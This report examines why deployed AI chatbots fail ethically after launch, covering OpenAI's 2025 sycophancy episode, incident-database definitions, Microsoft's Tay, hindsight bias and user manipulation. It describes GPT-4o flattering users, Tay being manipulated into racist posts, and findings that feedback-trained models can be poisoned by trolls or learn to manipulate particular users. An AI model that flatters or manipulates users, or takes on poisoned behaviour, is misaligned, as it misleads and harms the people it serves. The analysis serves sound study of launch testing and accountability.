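# Why deployed AI systems keep failing ethically after launch, and what testing before launch can anticipate

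## What launch testing is, and what counts as an ethical failure after launch

Companies that build AI systems test them before release. They score the system's answers to questions, have experts try it out and sometimes ask people to attack it. Some systems pass these tests but then insult members of the public, mislead them or encourage them to do things that harm them. In one well-known case, users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. In another, a 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their anger. Critics tend to say afterwards that the makers should have foreseen such failures.

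Critics who say a failure was foreseeable are sometimes right, but a failure looks more obvious once it has happened. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual for a public archive of AI harms, Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn editors that a later recall or court verdict can make a risk seem to have been obvious earlier than it was. Judging what a maker could have foreseen requires knowing what the maker tested and what kind of harm is at issue.

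This report covers learning systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell from the code what such a system will do with a new input, so its makers have to test it.

Some AI systems keep learning from the public after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a "router" that selects which of several models answers a question, and that OpenAI trains continuously on signals such as users switching models. Before launch, testers can examine only the starting version of a system that keeps learning. Other systems stay fixed until the maker ships an update, so testers examine the same version that people will use.

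The line between "fixed" models and models that learn from the public is somewhat blurry. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained the April 2025 update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. The public was therefore shaping a "fixed" model too, but in batches that were each reviewed before release. ChatGPT can also remember things about a user, which changes its replies without new training.

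### What counts as a failure

Launch is when a system or an update reaches people outside the team that built it, all at once or in stages. A post-launch ethical failure happens when a released system harms or wrongs people in a way its makers did not intend. This definition excludes three things that look similar.

A malfunction alone is not an ethical failure. Atherton and McGregor leave a chatbot outage out of their archive, even if thousands of people complain, unless it does real damage, such as interrupting emergency care. Software that works properly can also cause harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the archive includes cases with no technical failing.

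Harm that the maker knew about and accepted is also not a failure in the sense meant here. Suppose a lender finds in testing that its scoring software turns down too many creditworthy people from poor districts, and releases it anyway because it saves money. The tests caught the problem, and the fault lies in the decision to release. The distinction is less clear when makers can forecast a behaviour's prevalence, which is how often it will occur in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports such forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, made before a model came out. If a company forecasts ten bad replies in every 100,000, launches, and gets ten, it has in effect accepted those ten. If it gets a hundred, or if the ten hurt people in a way that nobody had considered, that is a failure. Better forecasting will therefore mean that some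 harm that would have been unforeseen is instead accepted, but it won't make that harm any less serious.

Any tool can also be misused. A swindler who clones somebody's voice to trick a relative out of money is using a voice-cloning program for what it does. Atherton and McGregor log such frauds as misuse, separately from security cases such as a customer-support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into handing over control of an account. The attacker also had bad intentions, but the chatbot did something its makers presumably meant it to refuse, so the case counts as a failure. A company that sells a voice cloner without safeguards may also have failed ethically, but if it knew what swindlers would do with the product, the complaint is about harm it accepted.

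Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool for precedents and gets invented ones. If the lawyer notices while drafting, the tool has made an error but nobody has been harmed. If the invented precedents go into a court filing, the court and the other parties, who may never have used the tool, have to deal with them. Atherton and McGregor treat only the filing as an incident, and cite a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell as an example. The lawyer should have checked the precedents, but Atherton and McGregor do not require the AI to be the sole cause, only that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. By that standard, the filing is an ethical failure and the draft is a malfunction, even though the tool's output was identical. This makes testing before launch difficult, because a tester sees the output and has to guess what people will do with it.

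An incident involving YouTube's recommendation software is harder to classify. The software allegedly showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to viewers who already doubted that the election was legitimate. If so, it need not have malfunctioned. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm, but they see a considerable danger to society if polarised political debate counts as a harm in itself. The archive includes the incident, and it also fits the definition if people can be wronged collectively when none of them can point to an injury. People who reject that premise will exclude the incident, and more detail about the software won't settle the disagreement.

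### A launch review, step by step

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. OpenAI's 2025 account of the sycophancy episode describes how the company reviewed new ChatGPT models at the time. Each review examined a candidate model, into which engineers had often merged many small changes after testing each one separately.

The first item on the list is offline evaluations, which are sets of test material that staff run without involving users. OpenAI used them to test mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treated the results as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The company learns from these scores whether the candidate model does well on what someone thought to test.

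Experienced staff also spend a good deal of time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, and they look for anything that feels wrong despite good scores. Because their opinions aren't quantified, they are easier to discount when the scores look fine. In April 2025 some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

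The safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had tests for deception and for hallucination (confidently stating false things), but used them more to track progress than to block a release. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, reviewers also checked whether the release could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

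In red teaming, people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. The aim is to check whether safeguards against known harms withstand determined attempts to get around them, and to find risks that nobody had listed. OpenAI described this as a step for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so by that description a routine update could go out without it. OpenAI says outsiders also contribute through independent evaluations, reviews of its testing methods, and trials in which subject experts use a model on real tasks from their field.

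The next step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage with the same data for the old one. These measures show whether people like the new version, but a flattering model could do very well on them without being good for its users. Because an A/B test puts the model in front of the public, it is strictly the first stage of the launch rather than a test before it.

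The next stage is the rollout, which in April 2025 began on a Thursday and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Only at this point, with the model already released to all users, could the company find out how it behaved with them.

Other developers' reviews will differ in the details, but the main components are common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations and red teaming as the usual safety assessments, and notes that both test for failures somebody has anticipated, under controlled conditions.

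After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to have volunteers try some models before launch. Additions to the tests are the easiest of these changes for outsiders to track. OpenAI later announced that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests, and the GPT-5.1 system card confirms that both became part of the review before release. By June 2026 the company was also using deployment simulation, in which it replays past conversations with an unreleased model to see how the model would have replied.

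Safety review now also starts earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for good responses. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, public release is the last of three stages, after containment during research and close monitoring while staff use the model internally. OpenAI (2026) has also published a framework relating its practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The sequence from 2025 is still a good guide to what happens around a launch, but it no longer covers all the checks.

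### What incident databases record

Much of what the public knows about failures after launch comes from incident databases. The AI Incident Database, which is run according to Atherton and McGregor's manual, held more than 750 incidents in 2024, drawn from over 3,000 published reports. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and its editors do not rule on whether every claim is true.

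To decide whether a submission belongs, editors check for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system (though not necessarily the exact model), a causal role for that system, some harm or credible near-harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Requiring an event excludes a lot of worrying material. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe a backlog of submissions that built up over the first two years because they did not meet this requirement. The database now files these separately as "issues". For example, a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack is an issue until somebody carries out the attack.

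An event counts as near-harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot starts moving dangerously, it is near-harm when a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because its own safeguard worked. It is also near-harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice.

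Other bodies define incidents differently. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD uses "incident" for harm that has occurred and "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues interpret as excluding near misses. California's SB 53 mostly requires actual harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Sidhu and colleagues still found the definitions inconsistent a year later.

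Ethical failures are hard to count even once they are defined. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or a separate one for each family, and they cannot say exactly when it began or ended. They also point out that a popular chatbot that only rarely makes things up can still affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. An editor may reasonably group many such events under one entry, but the number of entries is then a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

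The larger problem is that an editor can record a harm only after somebody notices it and publishes something about it. Atherton and McGregor expect their archive to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. They also expect it to miss harm inside private organisations, harm that looks like ordinary administration, and much of the harm to marginalised groups. Analyses built on the archive have the same gaps, including MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify the same reports. Companies with full access to their own logs miss things too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services.

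A count of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen relative to how much a system is used. A company with 40 recorded incidents in a billion conversations would have ten times as many incidents as a company with four in a million, but its rate per conversation would be a hundred times lower. Outsiders seldom know how many conversations there were, so Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to use counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure.

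The archive's editors also normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, so a harm that a review caught in time has no entry. The archive therefore holds many cases that got through review, but nobody can use it to work out what share of dangerous flaws reviews catch.

### Three kinds of failure

Three kinds of failure recur among such cases, and launch reviews miss each for a different reason. The first is manipulation by users, who push a system into doing what its makers meant it to refuse, as they did with Tay. Red teamers look for this before launch, but a small group has to anticipate the attempts of everyone who will try after release.

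Bystanders are people affected by a system they don't use and who never agreed to be affected, such as the other parties to a lawsuit in which one side files precedents the system invented. A/B tests don't collect thumbs-down ratings from them. OpenAI's 2025 list includes them mainly as possible victims of a malicious user.

Some harm builds up only through repeated use. A single flattering reply from GPT-4o might harm nobody, but months of them could seriously harm someone who relies on the model for personal advice. OpenAI's list had no step for following the same person over months.

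A single event can be of more than one kind. The attacker manipulated the support chatbot into handing over an account, and this harmed the account's owner, who may never have interacted with the chatbot.

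## When a failure was foreseeable: the case of Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a flippant American teenager, on Twitter and messaging apps such as Kik on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians, and meant it to pick up more language from the people it talked to online. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

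A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, and urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. According to IEEE Spectrum, the trolls used Tay's "repeat after me" function, which let anyone dictate a tweet, and Tay also absorbed some of what they wrote and reused it unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". A report by The Verge, archived in the AI Incident Database, found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had dictated.

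Tay posted some offensive replies without any campaign to provoke them. The reporter who wrote MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) had only teased Tay about a question on pop singers when it replied with a tweet about rape. Tay also attacked people by name, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) lists the game developer Zoë Quinn and the critic Anita Sarkeesian among the targets.

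Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay came back briefly by accident, and Microsoft withdrew it again. Its successor, Zo, ended conversations about politics and religion.

Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had done a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions, and had gone to Twitter only once they were comfortable with how Tay dealt with users. They had prepared for many types of abuse, he wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the oversight was, so outsiders cannot tell how hard it would have been to find.

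Lee said that the team ran the stress tests "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A tester with that goal tries different things from one who wants the bot to disgrace its maker. The team had thought about some sensitive subjects. According to New America, Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

Microsoft also had an earlier success to draw on, its chatbot XiaoIce, which had been running in China since 2014 and, according to Lee, had some 40 million users. He described Tay as a test of whether a similar bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". But the journalist Peter Bright, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A tale of two chatbots*, suggested that Chinese censorship, and the caution it teaches users, may well have kept XiaoIce out of trouble. If so, its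 two years of good behaviour in China were little guide to how a bot would fare on Twitter, which already had a reputation for harassment.

### Three senses of "foreseeable"

Lee took full responsibility for "not seeing this possibility ahead of time". The "possibility" could be any of three things, and the case against Microsoft looks very different for each.

Described most narrowly, Tay's failure was that users from 4chan found it on its first day and got it to post those particular tweets. Nobody could have predicted that, yet some legal definitions of foreseeability come close to requiring such a prediction. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) describes foreseeability as the ability to predict, when the maker created or sold the system, the possibility and likelihood of a specific harm. Under a definition like that, whether a harm was foreseeable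 depends heavily on how specifically a court describes it.

In a broader sense, a failure is foreseeable if the maker can predict that kind of event. A maker can foresee strangers getting a public chatbot to post abuse without knowing who will do it or when. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies the same idea to lawyers whose AI tools invent precedents. If invention follows in a calculable way from a model's design and input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk, even though nobody can say which court filing will contain an invented precedent.

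In the broadest sense, a failure is foreseeable if we know only that the system will do something unexpected. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that if a type of model is known to be erratic, erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, and it should not matter which "flaming rat disaster" results. The phrase alludes to an American case in which a worker was cleaning a machine with petrol in a room with a gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded. The court held the employer liable. But the case better supports a narrower sense, in which the kind of event must be foreseeable. Anyone could have foreseen a fire where petrol vapour meets a flame, even if nobody would have thought of the rat. Knowing only that a chatbot may do something odd is less specific, like knowing that something in that room may go wrong.

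People who argue about Tay often confuse these senses of "foreseeable". Lee's remark about a "specific attack" addresses whether Microsoft should have foreseen that particular event, but most critics were complaining that it hadn't foreseen that kind of event. Other critics show only that Tay was unpredictable, then write as if Microsoft should have expected racist tweets.

### The argument from learning software

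Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that the makers of learning software such as Tay are responsible for what it becomes. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, which includes Tay but excludes models that stay fixed between updates.

Wolf and colleagues start from the claim that software which learns from the public can acquire behaviour nobody specified. Conventional software has fixed code at release, so somebody can usually trace an error to its cause. This is much harder with a neural network that keeps changing as it runs, because nobody understands it in the same way. The claim is true, and the remark about Gervais is a good example of it, but Tay as a whole fits the claim less well than the paper suggests. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which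 the paper does not discuss and which a bot that never learned anything could also have had. The function made Tay's failure easier to foresee, since a tester could have exposed the problem by typing one sentence, but that has little to do with learning.

The next premise is that the makers know this about their software. Wolf and colleagues had published warnings in 2008 and again in 2011, when they wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They also infer that Microsoft was well aware that Tay might do harm, because Lee described filters and stress tests. The inference is reasonable for harm in general, but they concede that it is unclear whether the developers knew of the vulnerability before release. Testing is also awkward evidence of awareness, because a company that tested nothing would look more innocent than one that tested a lot.

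Microsoft's own publicity is evidence that Tay's failure was foreseeable. The company predicted that Tay would improve by talking to the public, and it had no reason to think Tay would pick up only good language that way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more generally, about negligence claims against AI developers, that it is dangerous to presume developers can accurately predict good outcomes when their lawyers will argue that harm was impossible to predict.

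The third premise adapts a legal maxim: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". The original maxim, about ignorance of the law, is fair largely because people can look the law up, but nobody can look up what a learning chatbot will say next week. A more defensible version is that the makers knew how little they knew and went ahead anyway, like a driver who keeps up speed in fog. But the makers of anything new don't know everything it will do, so the premise alone cannot distinguish a reckless launch from an acceptable one. That requires weighing the possible harm against the burden of preventing it. American courts often do this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Switching off "repeat after me" would have been almost no burden to Microsoft,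 so even a small chance of harm justified it.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the public's exposure to such software until they have tested it thoroughly in a controlled setting. Whether this would have helped with Tay depends on the kind of limit. Microsoft's user studies were a form of limited exposure, and they missed the problem, presumably because people who volunteer for a study seldom behave like trolls. Having staff read Tay's tweets before they went out is more promising, because nobody has to guess what will go wrong. Wolf and colleagues probably go too far in saying that human monitoring would have kept all of the offensive behaviour from the public, since Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute. But if a moderator needs five seconds per tweet, about nine people working at once could have kept up, and Microsoft could also have slowed Tay down.

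They make four demands:

- Developers must control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it picks up good behaviour and filters out bad. Wolf and colleagues would have had Microsoft regulate what people could say to Tay and experiment on volunteers.
- There must be better law and regulation, including something like the institutional review boards that vet university research on human subjects.
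- Developers must be exceptionally open and humble about what they do not know, since a review board cannot do its job without that information.
- Developers must add safeguards beyond those for other software, with more testing, more filtering and longer lead times before anyone outside the team feels the effects.

Candid, a social media app, has been offered as a contrast to Tay. Its software also learned from human conversation, but it scored people's posts and held back the worst, and never published anything it had composed itself. The comparison is a little unfair, because an app that only judges posts cannot show whether a bot can hold a conversation, which was the point of Tay. Candid does show that a developer could study a good deal of online language without letting the software publish its own writing.

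### Whether the warning is too general

Wolf and colleagues write that the developers should have expected Tay to surprise them, even if they could not anticipate this particular risk. A developer might reasonably reply that this doesn't help, because nobody can write a filter for something they don't foresee.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of operating it to judge its social benefits and risks straightforwardly from that experience. He considers releasing such a technology a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental when Google introduced it, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Wolf and colleagues say that Tay clearly meets the definition.

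His proposal responds to a problem that David Collingridge described and that van de Poel calls the control dilemma. People can change a technology easily early on, when they don't yet know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much may depend on the technology that change is difficult. One response is to try harder to predict the effects. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises will still occur and because people tend to focus on thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. The alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust.

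Even a maker who knows only that a system will surprise people can start small, keep staff watching and make sure the system is easy to switch off. Lee seemed to agree in part, writing that AI developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums" and to improve step by step. Yet he also called Twitter the logical place to reach "a massive group of users", which is a large first step. Microsoft could easily have taken a smaller one. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma hardly applied to Tay, since nobody depended on it yet and the company could switch it off at will.

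The objection still has some force. Advice to go slowly doesn't specify how small the first group should be, how long to wait or what to look for. To decide these things, a developer needs some idea of the kind of failure to expect. Van de Poel's framework adds conditions under which such experiments on the public are acceptable, but these don't indicate what kind of failure to expect either.

### Hindsight

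A more troubling objection is that Tay's failure may look foreseeable only because everyone knows how it ended. The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only this material. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

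Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several stories, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment he told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result, but knowing it still raised their estimates of its likelihood by 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other people who did not know the result had answered. Those who knew a result overestimated how likely it had seemed to those people by 8.7 points. The third experiment is the closest to what critics of Microsoft do when they judge what somebody else should have expected.

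Fischhoff also found that knowing the result changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won did not. Similarly, "repeat after me" now seems the obvious flaw in Tay, but before the launch it was presumably one playful feature among many.

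In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates heard evidence about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter and so prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The operator was worth hiring under Hand's formula if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who had to decide in advance, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Of those who learned that the city had decided against it and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Half of this second group heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but these instructions made almost no difference.

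Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study of 431 Brazilians by Seda and colleagues, found no significant difference in its planned comparisons and a small effect of 0.12 when it pooled them. The other, by Pinto (2024), reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may describe a single sample. The effect also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable afterwards than before.

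Hindsight bias is probably real, although its size varies a lot and it doesn't always make events look more foreseeable. It is a good reason to distrust a bare feeling that Microsoft should have known, but it doesn't show that Microsoft couldn't have known, because an event can look more obvious than it was and still have been fairly obvious. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* provides some support for this. Its participants lowered their average estimate from 58.9% to 49.2% when asked to judge again as if they didn't know the outcome. For Tay, reconstructing the past means asking what the developers could have read and tried before 23 March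 2016.

### Chatbots that do not learn from the public

Most current chatbots do not change their model while they talk to people, so the 2017 argument, read literally, does not apply to them. Trolls cannot teach such a model a slur to repeat to other users unless the developer trains a later version on those conversations.

This narrows the argument, but the makers of fixed models are no less responsible. A fixed model can still respond badly to an input that nobody tried before launch, and users have made later chatbots misbehave without permanently changing them. Developers also know in general terms how some of these failures arise, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues about invented precedents. The makers of a fixed model have less excuse for ignorance than Tay's makers did, because they can test the same version that the public will use. The argument applies more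 directly where a company trains updates on users' reactions, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### A fair test

Lawyers sometimes judge professionals by custom. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the English *Bolam* case, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny. This test works badly for a new technology. Wolf and colleagues themselves say that best practice for software that learns from the public was at an early stage, so there was little custom to judge Microsoft by in 2016.

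A fairer test has three conditions: the evidence existed before launch, a procedure that could be stated in advance could have found it without knowledge of the outcome, and the finding pointed to something the maker could do. This test excludes some tempting evidence. NDTV's *Not just Microsoft's Tay*, which reprints a Washington Post article, describes how users taught racist slurs to Bot or Not?, a 2014 game with a bot that learned from its players. The game is the closest precedent to Tay, but its creator, Anthony Garvan, revealed what users had taught the bot in a post the day after Tay's launch, so Microsoft's developers may have had no way of knowing about it.

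There was other evidence of the risk. Twitter's problem with abuse was common knowledge. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign that automatically turned people's mean tweets into cheerful pictures made of text, and the website Gawker used it to make the company's account publish passages from *Mein Kampf*. This publicly showed what happens when a brand's account repeats whatever strangers send it. Earlier, IBM researchers had to remove Urban Dictionary, a crowd-written dictionary of slang, from their Watson system after Watson picked up profanity from it.

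Tay's designers could also have looked for ways to misuse it without knowing 4chan's plans. Zoë Quinn wrote after the launch that designers should ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Asking this about each of Tay's functions would have immediately exposed the problem with "repeat after me." Alternatively, a few colleagues could have spent an afternoon trying to make Tay post something shameful.

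Microsoft could also have acted on the finding. MIT Technology Review's *How to fix Microsoft's offensive chatbot* (2016) lists several measures that others had suggested: a list of terms for Tay to avoid, a limit on learning from any single user, a ban on using newly learned material in public, or a human moderator. The article argues that none of these addresses the root problem, that Tay did not understand what it was saying. That is true, but Microsoft only needed to keep the abuse off Twitter, which did not require solving language understanding.

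By this test, the kind of event that happened on 23 March was foreseeable, at least for the tweets that users dictated, though the particular events were not. The case is less clear for what Tay learned and then said unprompted. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it "was made up", a phrase that contains no offensive word for a filter to catch. A rule against answering any question that mentions the Holocaust would have stopped that reply, but only if the team had thought of the subject beforehand. Holding back newly learned material, or having a person check it, would have required less imagination. Tay's unpredictability was also foreseeable and justified a smaller, more closely watched launch, but that alone gave Microsoft no particular reason to expect racist abuse.

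People who apply the test after a failure know what happened, so they may unconsciously choose a procedure that finds the flaw. One safeguard is to apply the same procedure to launches that went well. Quinn's question would probably have raised worries about XiaoIce too, yet XiaoIce went on to serve millions of people. Such a worry is therefore weak evidence that a launch will fail, but it can still justify a precaution that takes an afternoon.

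## Manipulation by users

Users did two different things to Tay. They fed it language that it later reused, and they dictated tweets through a feature that worked as designed. People call both of these manipulation, and they use the same word when somebody talks a chatbot with a fixed model into a reply that its makers meant it to refuse. Each calls for a different question before launch:

- Users can change what a system learns. The maker has to ask whose words and votes will train the system, and how much of the total any one group could supply.
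- Users can steer a fixed system within a conversation. The maker has to ask what the worst reply is that a persistent person could get, since an average over ordinary conversations won't reveal it.
- Users can turn a working feature against someone else. The maker has to put Zoë Quinn's question to each feature: how could someone use it to hurt people?

Turning a feature against someone differs from plain misuse, such as using a voice cloner for fraud, because hostile users make the feature do something its maker never intended.

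### Who supplies the training data

A small group of users can strongly influence what a system learns if each of them sends far more messages than a typical user. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are hostile, and each sends 50 messages for every one sent by an ordinary user. Out of 100 users, the hostile one sends 50 messages and the other 99 send one each, so the hostile 1% supplies 50 of the 149 messages, about a third of the data.

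More generally, if hostile users are a fraction *p* of all users and each sends *k* times as many messages as an ordinary user, their share of the data is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). A campaign on a message board raises *p* by bringing in more hostile people and *k* by giving them a reason to keep going. With 5% of users sending 50 messages each, the share is 72%. If the maker counts at most five messages per account, the original 1% supplies less than 5% of the data, though its members can get around the limit by opening extra accounts.

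Meta's researchers planned for this problem when the company put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper describing the system, divides users into "helpers" and "trolls" and reports what happened when researchers trained models on a mixture of the two. With helpers only, the trained model had an error rate of 4% on a safety benchmark. With half trolls and no filtering, the rate was 31%. Filters that judged each message separately reduced it to between 19% and 24%. The best filter reduced it to 12% by also considering what else the same user had written, which helps because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. Even when the researchers removed every troll, which they could do only because they knew who the trolls were, the rate was still 8%.

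Half trolls may sound far-fetched, but by the formula above, 1% of users could supply half the messages by sending 99 each.

The formula treats every message as equally influential, but in real training some may matter more than others, so hostile users may need far fewer messages than it suggests. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user's prompts and votes could lastingly change what a feedback-trained model tells everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which used simulated users, suggests that if a very small fraction of users reward harmful replies, a model may learn to manipulate those users in particular. Most testers could miss this because the model would behave normally with them.

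Companies that train updates on users' ratings face these risks too. Before launch, they can add simulated trolls to a trial run and measure how the model changes, much as Meta's researchers did.

### Why a sample of typical questions misses hostile users

A company that tries a chatbot on 1,000 typical questions learns roughly how often a typical user will get a bad reply. Hostile users, however, reword refused requests and try again, keeping the wordings that work. The company's test can miss these wordings because hardly anyone would type them by chance.

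Test results become even less informative when users share their tricks. Once somebody posts a wording that works, thousands of people can copy it, and an input that had almost never occurred may become common within hours. Any forecast based on past conversations assumes that people will keep asking roughly what they asked before, and that assumption fails when a trick spreads.

Red teamers search for failures, as hostile users do, so red teaming is a better guide to hostile use than a sample of questions. But the public has no deadline and can start again after every fix. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that in May 2026, US government investigators needed less than half a day to get seriously harmful answers from four leading chatbots.

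Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, prepared its chatbot Lee Luda (also written Iruda) for one kind of manipulation but encountered another. It released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the character of a 20-year-old female student. According to The Korea Times (2021), Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Within weeks, members of an online community were exchanging advice on how to draw Luda into sexual conversations, and other users were posting its remarks about minorities. Luda called lesbians "disgusting", said that Black people looked "creepy" and, when a user asked about disabled people, replied that they had to die. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on 11 January 2021.

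Luda's users had not taught it these views, although many people compared it to Tay. In the journalist Choi Eun-young's article *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that Luda did not immediately learn from conversations and that staff would first label what was acceptable to say. The privacy regulator's later investigation points to the company's own data as the source of Luda's hostile remarks. As Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains, Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, a messaging app. It also gave Luda 100 million messages by women in their twenties and programmed it to answer by selecting one of them. When Luda disparaged lesbians, it was therefore probably reusing a message that a real person had written to a friend or partner. The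 hostile material was there at launch, and users could draw it out just by asking about the subject.

Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that Scatter Lab said it had added a filter whenever it discovered a discriminatory expression during beta testing. This protects only against expressions that testers happen to find. Users who wanted sexual conversations got past the list of banned words with euphemisms. According to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*, the company conceded that filtering set terms could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

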